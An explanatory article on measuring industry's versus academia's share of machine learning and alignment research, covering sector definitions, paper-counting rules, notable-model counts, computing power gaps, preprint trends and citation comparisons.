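# Industry's share of machine learning research and of alignment research

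## What does it mean to say that a sector has a share of a research field?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Almost everything now sold as AI uses it. For decades universities and companies divided the research between them, but that division has weakened. Companies alone produced 91.6% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. A notable model is one that the research institute Epoch AI has listed, for instance because it advanced the state of the art or drew many citations. People often take figures like this to mean that research as a whole has moved from universities to industry.

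Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. The field is far smaller than machine learning as a whole, and is spread over universities, companies, nonprofit laboratories and government institutes. Telling whether it too has moved into companies requires measuring industry's share of it. But the same ten papers can give industry a fifth of a field or three fifths, depending on how they are counted.

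Industry's share of a field matters partly because it may affect who sets the research agenda. The Brookings policy analysis *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* argues that companies increasingly steer the direction of AI research and may neglect work that serves the public but earns little. Outsiders also want to check what companies say about their own systems, and this has become harder. Of 95 notable models in 2025, Stanford HAI counted 80 whose developers did not release the training code, which limits how far others can reproduce results or test safety claims.

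Funders have a more practical reason to ask. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out that a foundation wastes its money if it pays for research that companies would have done anyway. They suggest that funders consider research that companies are not pursuing. Among 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, they found none specifically on multi-agent safety (the risks that arise when AI systems interact), and they did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to study it.

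### Which organisations count as industry

Statistics offices have an established procedure for sorting research organisations into sectors. OECD's *Institutional sectors and classifications for R&D statistics* (2015), a chapter of the Frascati Manual that governments use to measure research, sets out four mutually exclusive sectors: business enterprise (industry), higher education (academia), government and private nonprofit.

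An organisation that provides formal university-level education belongs to higher education. Any other organisation belongs to business if it sells its output at an economically significant price. Among the rest, institutes whose research a university controls or administers also belong to higher education. The others belong to government if the state controls them and to the nonprofit sector if it does not.

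Even a nonprofit counts as business if it sells its services on the market or mainly serves businesses. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but it sells access to its models, so under this procedure it is industry. A nonprofit laboratory funded by fees for testing companies' models would also count as industry, although many people would call it independent.

The breadth of the word "industry" causes more confusion. In statistics on machine learning as a whole, it covers every company that does research, including chipmakers, banks and drug firms. Debates about alignment usually concern a handful of frontier AI companies, the ones that train the most capable general models. Delaney and colleagues set the threshold at models that take tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train, but they studied only three companies. They left out Meta, Microsoft and the parts of Google outside DeepMind,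 which they concede would qualify by some criteria.

Safety start-ups hope to make money from safety research or tools. They are industry in the OECD's sense, since their investors expect a return, but they are not frontier companies. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the venture capital invested in them at about $268 million.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that frontier companies write 5% of machine learning papers and other companies write 20%, while in alignment frontier companies write 15% and other companies, including start-ups, write 10%. Companies as a whole then write 25% of the papers in each field, but the frontier companies' share is three times as large in alignment as in machine learning. Both comparisons are legitimate. It would be a mistake to compare frontier companies' 15% of alignment with all companies' 25% of machine learning and conclude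 that alignment is less industrial. The mistake is easy to make because the available datasets differ in which companies they count as industry.

### What belongs to the field

Each sector's share of machine learning research as a whole is a baseline for comparison with alignment research, but there is no agreement on which papers to count. Stanford HAI used an automated classifier on a large bibliographic database and counted about 258,000 AI publications from 2024. The three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 8,905 papers that year. A baseline from the database covers nearly thirty times as many papers as one from the conferences, and there is no reason to expect companies to have the same share of both.

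The boundary of alignment research is even less clear. Most datasets cover technical AI safety research, a broader category that includes alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness, tests for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards against misuse. Delaney and colleagues likewise describe their category, "safe AI development", as related to alignment but broader.

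How broadly alignment is defined matters a good deal in practice. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, another LessWrong post, reports the results of using a language model to sort every paper that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, with 2026 incomplete. The model labelled 2,328 papers as AI safety and divided them into 17 subfields. Training models to behave as intended and "scalable oversight" (supervising systems whose work people struggle to judge) together account for 621 papers, a little over a quarter. Interpretability accounts for another 657, so counting it as part of alignment roughly doubles the size of the field.

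Alignment research overlaps with ordinary product development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, started as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues accept that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research. This complicates measuring companies' share in particular, since they have the most reason to do work that is both.

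### Inputs and outputs, stocks and flows

A sector can have a large share of a field's research inputs and a small share of its outputs, or the reverse. The inputs are people, computing power and money (Brookings also counts data). The outputs are models, papers and citations to those papers.

A count of notable AI models is partly a measure of spending. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* lists the grounds on which Epoch AI now counts a model as notable, including a training cost above a million dollars and more than a million monthly users. Both favour organisations with money and customers. Paper counts, by contrast, understate companies' share of safety research, because companies leave some of it unpublished when it would help competitors or people who want to misuse a model, or when nobody wanted the trouble of writing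 it up.

A share of people can mean a share of a company's staff or a share of the field's researchers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. That describes the companies' priorities but doesn't show how much of the field they employ. A company of 5,000 with 4% of its staff on safety would have 200 safety researchers, which is a fifth of the field if the field numbers 1,000. The share also depends on how part-time work is counted. A professor who spends one day a week on alignment adds one person to a headcount but 0.2 to a count of full-time equivalents (FTE), which adds up working time instead of people.

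A sector's share also depends on whether we count the stock of researchers, meaning how many the sector has now, or the flow, meaning how many join or leave it in a year. In an invented field of 1,000 people, 300 work in companies. The next year, 200 newcomers arrive, 120 of them join companies, and nobody leaves the field. Industry's share of the flow is 60%, but its share of the stock rises only from 30% to 35%. The year after, another 200 arrive and 90 of them join companies. Industry's share of the flow drops to 45%, but its share of the stock still rises, to about 36%. As long as companies take a larger share of newcomers than they already have of the field, their share of the field keeps growing, even in years when fewer newcomers choose industry than the year before.

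### Ten papers, counted three ways

Most machine learning papers have several authors, who often work in different sectors. In a hypothetical set of ten papers, four have only university authors, with three on each paper. Two have only company authors. The other four each have three university authors, one of whom led the work, and one company author.

| Counting rule | Industry | Academia | Total |
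|---|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation: a paper counts for every sector in which at least one author works | 60% | 80% | 140% |
| Lead affiliation: a paper counts only for the organisation that led it | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Fractions of authors: each author carries an equal part of the paper | 30% | 70% | 100% |

Under the any-affiliation rule, industry gets six of the ten papers, its own two and the four mixed ones. Under the lead rule, it gets only its own two. Under fractional counting, it gets three, because a quarter of each mixed paper is added to its own two.

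The choice of counting rule affects trends as well as levels. Suppose that a year later one company researcher has joined each of the four all-university teams and nothing else has changed. Industry's share rises from 60% to 100% if papers are counted by any affiliation and from 30% to 40% if they are counted by fractions, but it stays at 20% if they are counted by lead affiliation. A reader who saw only the first figure would think that companies had taken over the field, when they had only collaborated more.

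Specialists in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, have argued about these rules for decades. Counting by any affiliation is usually called full counting. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) records a common complaint against it, that the parts add up to more than the whole. The same review mentions a more charitable view, that full and fractional counts measure different concepts. Full counting measures participation, which is what one wants to know for some purposes. Many studies do not explicitly justify their choice of counting method, according to *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020).

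The case for fractional counting is stronger when comparing fields. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, showed that full counting favours fields with a lot of co-authorship, because it counts each joint paper several times. They studied citations across the sciences, but the same problem affects sector shares. If alignment papers mix sectors more often than machine learning papers do, an any-affiliation count will make alignment look more industrial even if companies contribute no more to it.

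Waltman and van Eck also prefer dividing credit for a paper by author rather than by organisation. If nine authors work for one organisation and a tenth works for another, an even split between the organisations gives the tenth author's employer half the credit. When an author has two employers, such as a university and a company where they work part-time, that author's share is divided between the two employers.

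Counting papers by lead affiliation also has a weakness, because someone must decide which organisation led each paper. The common shortcut is to use the first author's affiliation, which fails when authors list themselves alphabetically. The conference survey of AI safety papers used a language model to assign each paper a lead organisation. By that measure, Google DeepMind led 42 papers, fewer than the 48 led by MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers. When every affiliation is counted, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, more than any other organisation. According to the survey's notes, the model assigned the lead more readily to non-corporate organisations than to companies, so some of the change in ranking comes from the procedure.

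Epoch AI uses another rule for models, recording a collaboration between industry and academia only when each supplies at least 30% of the authors. The four mixed papers above would not qualify, because only a quarter of their authors are in companies.

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, demonstrated gender and racial bias in commercial facial-recognition systems. Brookings cites the study as an example of the outside audits that academics may lose the means to perform. In an any-affiliation count, the study would also be an industry paper because of Gebru's affiliation.

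Any rule for assigning papers to sectors works only for papers whose authors' employers are known. Stanford HAI excludes the others from its sector shares. There may be many of them, since it could not assign even a country to 39.3% of AI publications in 2024.

### Following, lagging and diverging

We can define what it would mean for alignment research to follow the same trend as machine learning if we hold the measure, the counting rule and the definition of industry fixed. Let B be industry's share of machine learning research and A its share of alignment research. Suppose B was 20% in 2015, 30% in 2020 and 40% in 2025.

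- Alignment follows if A changes in the same direction, by about the same number of percentage points, over the same years: 35%, 45%, 55%.
- It lags if A repeats B's change some years later. With a delay of five years A would read 35%, 35%, 45%, since the ten points that B gained by 2020 reach alignment only by 2025.
- It diverges if A moves the other way, say 35%, 30%, 25%, or stays put for good while B moves.

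All of these series start at 35%, well above the baseline, but this doesn't affect the test, which compares changes rather than levels. A field can start out more industrial than machine learning and still follow it. Real data will also include cases that don't fit neatly into any of the three. If B rises by twenty points and A by five over the same years, alignment has moved in the same direction as machine learning, but only a quarter as far, and it is better to report that than to force a label on it.

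Lagging is the hardest of the three to establish. The lagging field in the example has the same 35% share in 2020 as in 2015, so its figures up to then don't distinguish it from a field whose share will never change. Only a longer series can do that, and the series for alignment are short and start with very few papers. By the LessWrong survey's count, the three big conferences accepted nine AI safety papers in 2019, so reassigning one would move a sector's share by eleven points. The yearly total did not pass a hundred until 2023.

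## How far has industry overtaken academia in models and computing power?

Companies' lead over universities is widest in producing well-known models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them, a university alone produced one, companies and universities together produced five, and other organisations produced two. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of the 95.

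Tsinghua University is listed on four of the models and the University of Illinois on three. But under Epoch AI's 30% rule for joint models, a company's model with a few university authors counts as industry's.

### How the lead changed hands

Until 2014 universities released more notable models than companies did, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Companies have led since. The table below gives the counts that Stanford HAI first published for each recent year. The 2022 counts come from a news report, Silicon Republic's *Industry has overtaken academia in AI dominance, report claims* (2023), and the 2023 counts come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). The last column gives each year's total as of February 2026.

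| Year | Industry | Academia | Joint | All notable models, as counted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32 | 3 | not given | 91 |
| 2023 | 51 | 15 | 21 | 119 |
| 2024 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 98 |
| 2025 | 87 | 1 | 5 | 95 |

The totals grow after publication because Epoch AI keeps adding models it had missed. In the 2025 edition, the number of notable models fell from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024, and Stanford HAI suggested that larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new approaches might explain the drop. A year later, the counts for those two years had risen to 119 and 98, which reduced the drop from 44 models to 21.

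The count of one academic model for 2025 is therefore provisional. Stanford HAI gave a similar warning about the count of zero for 2024, because academic papers can take years to gain recognition. Later additions probably won't change the main finding, since industry's share would still be 83% if Epoch AI added ten university models for 2025 and nothing else.

The year-to-year changes are much less reliable. In the first published counts, industry's share rose from about 59% in 2023 to 90% in 2024, while academia went from 15 models to none. Late recognition of models can't explain this, because both counts date from a few months after the year they cover. Either universities abruptly stopped producing such models, or part of the jump comes from how Epoch AI selects and classifies them.

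### How a model gets onto the list

A high training cost or more than a million monthly users is enough to make a model notable. The cost threshold is $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Epoch AI also accepts a model that has any one of the following:

- more than 5,000 citations
- the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark (a standard test for comparing models)
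- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

A company can pass the cost test on the day it releases a model, while a university usually has to set a benchmark record or wait for citations. The citation threshold has also risen; another Epoch AI page still lists the older one of 1,000.

The search also favours well-known developers. Epoch AI's staff watch the news, benchmarks and releases from the main laboratories. They aim to add the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models made since 2018 and probably worse in specialised areas such as audio generation. When a model comes in several sizes, Epoch AI prefers the version that took the most computing power to train.

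Epoch AI estimates that, among models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, there could easily be four times as many published models as notable ones. Nobody has sorted the other models by sector, and industry's share of them could be quite different from its share of notable models.

Because of the cost test, a count of notable models partly measures spending. To find out whether the shift toward industry is more than an effect of the definition, we need measurements that don't use that test.

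### Two earlier measurements of the shift

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published an article in *Science* on industry's growing influence over AI research. They examined the inputs to research (data, people and computing power) and its outputs. Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* summarises their findings for MIT's business school.

In 2021, companies' image classification models had on average 29 times as many parameters as universities' models. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is used here as a stand-in for computing power. Companies were also hiring most new AI PhDs. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, the same amount that Google's parent company had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

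Companies' share of conference papers rose, but their share of the largest models rose far more, from 11% of the ten largest in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Ahmed and colleagues also tracked who held the record on 20 benchmarks. Companies, alone or with universities, held it 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 onward.

Both of these output measures are biased towards industry. Ranking by size picks out the models that cost the most to build, and a record that a company shared with a university was counted as industry's. Size has also become a poor proxy for computing power. Stanford HAI notes that reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years while training compute has kept rising. Still, the rise from 62% to 91% is hard to dismiss, since the same counting rule applied in both periods.

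*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most training compute for their time. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. Teams working only in companies made around 81% in 2022. A model counted as notable if it was highly cited, historically important or the best of its time. Cost was not a criterion, so the shift can't be a result of counting models as notable because they were expensive.

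The divide was widest in the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The largest such model from an academically led team, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest, even though it ran on a US national laboratory's supercomputers. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that the divide may be smaller in China, because Chinese research organisations produced a notable share of the large models made outside industry.

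They attribute the gap only partly to money. Large clusters also need specialist engineers, whom universities seldom employ, and many of the leading corporate laboratories belong to companies that sell cloud computing. Academics also work on a wider range of problems, many of which need little computing. More chips would not close the part of the gap that comes from what academics choose to study.

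### Who has the computing power

The world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Stanford HAI puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips) at the end of 2025. Sales are growing more slowly than in 2023, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has still grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, compared with about 1.6 million for all the Nvidia and Google AI chips in the world at the end of 2023.

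Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figure is uncertain because the data don't cover every owner and Epoch AI can't name the owners of a significant minority of the chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five frontier developers were using in December 2025, from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI. The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or a little over a third of the world's stock. Much of that isn't used for research, since OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to run models for customers.

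Frontier companies don't use most of the world's AI computing power, and universities could in principle rent some of the rest, but few have the money. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed academics in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* and found that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Renting is also poor value for steady use. A machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

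### One frontier training run on a university cluster

In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's xAI in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A typical shared university cluster has a few hundred data-centre GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing), according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation. For example, a cluster might have 300 A100s, each of which can perform 310 trillion operations per second, according to Khandelwal and colleagues.

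- The cluster's speed is 300 × 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 9.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second.
- The run takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 9.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> ≈ 5.4 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 170 years.

Real training runs don't reach the rated speed. If we assume this one reached 40% of it, the run would take about 430 years, even with the whole campus cluster devoted to it.

The same cluster could finish a training run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations in about a month. Epoch AI calls any model above that threshold large-scale, so a university that gave its whole cluster to one project could train a large-scale model, though not one near the frontier.

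A national machine would come much closer. One Swiss respondent to the survey mentioned a plan for a machine with 10,000 H100s for all the country's universities. In Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, four H100s trained a small language model in 8 days, while four A100s took 18. Assuming the same speedup over A100s at 40% utilization, the Swiss machine would need nearly six years for Grok 4's training run.

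The final training run also uses a small part of the computing power needed to develop a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024, and that most of the rest went on research and experiments. The shares were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. To repeat all the research behind a model, including failed experiments, a university might need five to ten times the computing power of the final run.

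Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so an academic cluster that doubled in size every year would still fall further behind.

### What academics can use

Khandelwal and colleagues' survey is the most direct evidence on how much computing power academics have. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and those with more access could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Forty-one percent had a cluster that couldn't spread one job over several machines, which limits the size of model they can train. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming-class GPUs.

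The survey covered only 50 researchers, about 60% of them PhD students, from 35 institutions. It spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people with a grievance about computing may have been more likely to answer. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 first authors, mostly academics, about what they had used for particular papers on large general-purpose models. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs. The two surveys agree well, although researchers may have wanted many more GPUs than they used.

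Academics can do more with four GPUs than many of them assume. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, took 64 GPUs three days to train. After searching for the most efficient settings, Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s could repeat the training in 18 days, using less than half the GPU time. But a version with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four GPUs 170 days.

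Findings differ on how large the gap is in everyday research. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 2,333 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference and found that teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful, on average, as academic teams did. Hao and colleagues found no strong link between GPU use and whether a paper's senior author worked in a university or a company. These findings may be compatible, because a few very large projects can pull up an average. Besiroglu and colleagues noted that some industry teams had much the same resources as academics, while about 30% had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. The typical company paper may therefore need little more computing power than the typical university paper, while the most expensive projects are nearly all in companies.

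Hardware in published research has improved since 2020, but far more slowly than at the frontier. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted GPU details from papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers that gave these details, the median reported computing capacity rose fourteenfold, from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equivalent to about four A100s. At the frontier, fivefold growth a year comes to a factor of about 3,000 over the same period.

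Governments have started to provide researchers with computing power, but far less than companies buy. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the US pilot of a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for an operations centre, which is now working out how a permanent version will run. The award is for the centre, not for all the computing the government will provide, but a hundred awards of that size would equal only about 7% of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spending on computing in 2026.

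Public computing power also tends to go to the universities that already have the most. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive US universities made up about 71% of users of national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. ACCESS, which allocates time on many of these machines, is funded only until 2027. Allen and Taufer ask whether its successors will reach institutions with fewer resources, and whether they will serve computing research beyond AI.

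### What a count of models leaves out

A count of notable models is good evidence of who can afford to build leading systems, but much weaker evidence of who does research, because most research doesn't produce a new model. Epoch AI's documentation gives the example of *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, which trained small models to study how performance changes with computing power. The paper fails every test for notability because its models were cheap and it wasn't an attempt to set a record. Much alignment research is similar, so industry's 91.6% share would be a misleading baseline for it.

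Chen and colleagues found that computing power was only weakly related to influence, as measured by citations, in papers from 2020 to 2023. The fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of all the reported GPU capability but only 27–32% of the citations. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citation rank among papers on the same topic from the same year. The result is limited because only 38.5% of the papers gave both the type and number of their GPUs, and the sample excludes work that companies never published.

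*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compares companies by publications, citations, number of authors, largest training runs and how widely others adopted their algorithms. Under the last measure, a company gets credit for an idea even if someone else later pays to scale it up.

Other researchers can also build on a company's model. Google released the language model BERT in 2018. By Besiroglu and colleagues' count, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied or used BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. A list of notable models counts BERT once, as an industry model, and leaves out the papers that built on it.

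## Has industry also overtaken academia in papers and citations?

Industry has mostly not overtaken academia in papers and citations. Companies build nearly all the notable models, but universities still write most of the papers. By Stanford HAI's count for 2024, academic institutions produced 68.1% of AI publications, government institutions 12.4%, companies 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%.

Companies have a larger share in the two leading countries, about 24.5% in the United States and 18% in China. These figures are hard to reconcile with the world figure. The United States, China and Europe produced about 60% of the publications with a known country. If companies wrote 24.5% of the papers in the United States, 18% in China and at least 10% in Europe, they could have written only about 3% everywhere else, which seems low for a group that includes India, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Stanford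 HAI probably treats joint papers differently in its two charts, so the national shares are more reliable for comparing countries with one another than with the world.

### AI preprints from 2021 to 2025

AI researchers usually post their papers online as preprints before a journal or conference reviews them. For *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected the papers posted from 2021 to 2025 in the artificial intelligence category of arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. Many of these papers are mainly about machine learning, computer vision or language processing.

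They took the authors' employers from OpenAlex, the bibliographic database that Stanford HAI also uses, or from the web version of each paper. A language model then labelled each paper academic, industry, mixed or unknown, using the authors' email addresses if it found no institution. It was right 93% of the time on 100 hand-checked papers. The scheme has no category for nonprofits, which matters little for AI as a whole but would distort a count of alignment papers.

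The last two columns of the table follow from Maganur and Kejriwal's counts.

| Year | Academic only | Industry only | Mixed | Unknown | Any company author, classified papers | Any company author, unknowns reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,241 | 729 | 2,528 | 4,021 | 38.3% | 35.6% |
| 2022 | 6,358 | 822 | 3,186 | 4,438 | 38.7% | 35.5% |
| 2023 | 9,784 | 1,219 | 4,623 | 6,221 | 37.4% | 31.9% |
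| 2024 | 15,027 | 1,902 | 6,412 | 9,720 | 35.6% | 35.1% |
| 2025 | 18,335 | 2,594 | 7,441 | 16,462 | 35.4% | 36.3% |

Among the papers the model could classify, the share with a company author fell by about three percentage points. But the model couldn't classify around a third of all papers, and 37% of those from 2025. To correct for this, Maganur and Kejriwal read 50 of the papers it couldn't classify from each year and assigned the rest in the same proportions, which eliminated the fall.

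The correction doesn't show a rise either. In a sample of 50, the share of papers with a company author is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, which makes the share for the whole year's papers uncertain by four or five points. The 2023 dip may have appeared only because the 50 papers drawn that year happened to include few from companies. The data for December 2025 are also incomplete, with just 12 mixed papers among more than 3,000. Companies seem to have taken part in roughly a third of AI preprints throughout the period, with no clear trend.

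### How often companies and universities write together

Maganur and Kejriwal also compared the number of mixed papers with what chance would produce. The share of mixed papers isn't enough for this, because a larger team is more likely to include someone from each sector, and the average team grew from 4.4 authors in 2021 to 5.5 in 2025. Their Normalized Collaboration Index divides the observed share of mixed papers in a month by the share expected from random teams of the same sizes. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the proportion of academics among all authors and p<sub>I</sub> the proportion of company researchers. A random team of k authors then includes both with probability

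P(k) = 1 − [(1 − p<sub>A</sub>)<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p<sub>I</sub>)<sup>k</sup> − (1 − p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>I</sub>)<sup>k</sup>]

Here (1 − p<sub>A</sub>)<sup>k</sup> is the chance that a team has no academics, and (1 − p<sub>I</sub>)<sup>k</sup> is the chance that it has no company researchers. Both terms include teams with neither, so the last term corrects for counting them twice. The expected share is the average of P(k) over the month's papers.

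If each mixed paper had equal numbers of academic and company authors, the published counts and team sizes imply that about 72% of authors were academics and 28% worked in companies. A team of five drawn at random from these authors would be mixed about 80% of the time. If 20% of papers are actually mixed, the index is 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. The monthly values were mostly between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after the unknown papers were reassigned, with no sustained rise.

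The index stayed level, so it only weakly supports Maganur and Kejriwal's conclusion that the institutional divide in AI research is deepening. A value below 1 is also unsurprising, since people mostly write papers with colleagues from their own workplace. Researchers from two different universities would probably also score well below 1.

### Why 11.5% and 36% can both be right

Part of the gap between the two estimates of industry's share comes from the counting rule. Stanford HAI's sector shares add up to 100%, so a joint paper can't count in full for both sectors. With the unknown papers reassigned, the preprints of 2025 give three different answers:

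- 8.7% if only papers written entirely by company researchers count
- 22.5% if each mixed paper counts as half a company paper
- 36.3% if one company author is enough

The rest of the gap comes from what each count covers. Nearly half of the publications Stanford HAI counts are journal articles, many of them far from the work companies do. Poleg's *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors* also uses OpenAlex but counts every article with at least one company author. Even so, these are only a small minority of the articles. According to *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026), Färber and Tampakis (2024) examined about 77,000 AI papers and found that some 5,300 (7%) involved a company.

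Industry's share is similarly low at less prominent conferences. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) found that 74 of the 1,032 papers at Brazil's main AI conference from 2015 to 2025 had a company author. The bank Itaú Unibanco had the most papers of any company.

The preprint figure is the better baseline for alignment research, because much of that research appears as preprints or at the large machine learning conferences. The comparison is fair only if an alignment paper also counts as industry research when any of its authors has an industry affiliation.

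### The rise and fall at leading conferences

At the most competitive conferences, companies' share of papers rose during the 2010s and has since slipped. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, 2026) used a language model to analyse 56,800 papers published at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021, then declined notably. They checked 160 papers by hand and found that the model had identified the authors' sector correctly in 95.6% of them.

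*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) found much the same by a different method, extracting affiliations from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at AAAI and IJCAI. The share of papers written jointly by companies and universities was steady until 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and fell in 2022 and 2023. Academics led most of the joint papers. The companies involved were mostly not today's frontier developers. Microsoft Research Asia had 612 joint papers and Alibaba had 544, while Google had 57.

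Corporate funding shows a similar peak. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences, excluding NeurIPS. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These figures include every corporate funder the researchers could identify, not only Big Tech. They are lower than the shares based on authors, partly because company employees don't have to acknowledge their employer as a funder.

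Industry had not overtaken academia in language processing research by 2022. For *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues searched 78,187 papers for authors from the 100 largest listed technology companies. Their share rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. At EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, it rose from 3% to about a quarter over the decade to 2022. These figures leave out OpenAI and other unlisted companies. Abdalla and colleagues also looked up 681 authors from one 2022 conference by hand and found that 30% worked in industry.

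The decline is also uneven across AI. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the share of machine learning papers involving a company fell to 11.4% in 2020–2024, while the share in computer vision rose quickly. The share in web search and information retrieval has stayed between 40% and 60%. If alignment papers are mostly about language models, a baseline for all of AI may not match the trend in the research closest to them.

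Affiliations have also become harder to interpret. In *From Beijing to San Francisco* (2025), an analysis of the papers at NeurIPS 2025, Praas, Spanz and colleagues note that many leading authors now hold posts at both a university and a major AI laboratory. One such author can be enough to make a paper count as an industry–academia collaboration.

### Who gets cited

Company research does better in citations than in numbers of papers. Gnewuch and Ruas compared papers by source of funding:

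| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Multiplying mean citations per paper by the number of papers gives company-funded work about 22% of all citations, from 10% of the papers. Publicly funded and nonprofit-funded work has about 64%, so companies still have much less influence than academia's funders.

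Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers are highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. This comparison is misleading. The percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. The threshold for a highly cited paper is therefore 570 citations in the company-funded group and 893 in the publicly funded one. Larger groups also tend to get lower percentages, because the h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers. Median citation counts are a fairer comparison, and the median for company-funded papers is twice as high.

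Industry funding may not be the cause of the higher citation counts. Companies can choose to fund researchers who are already well known, and they release software and datasets that other people cite when they use them. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, Meta's machine learning library. They also report a correlation of only 0.133 between funding type and citations. By the usual measure, the square of the correlation, funding type accounts for under 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% they state.

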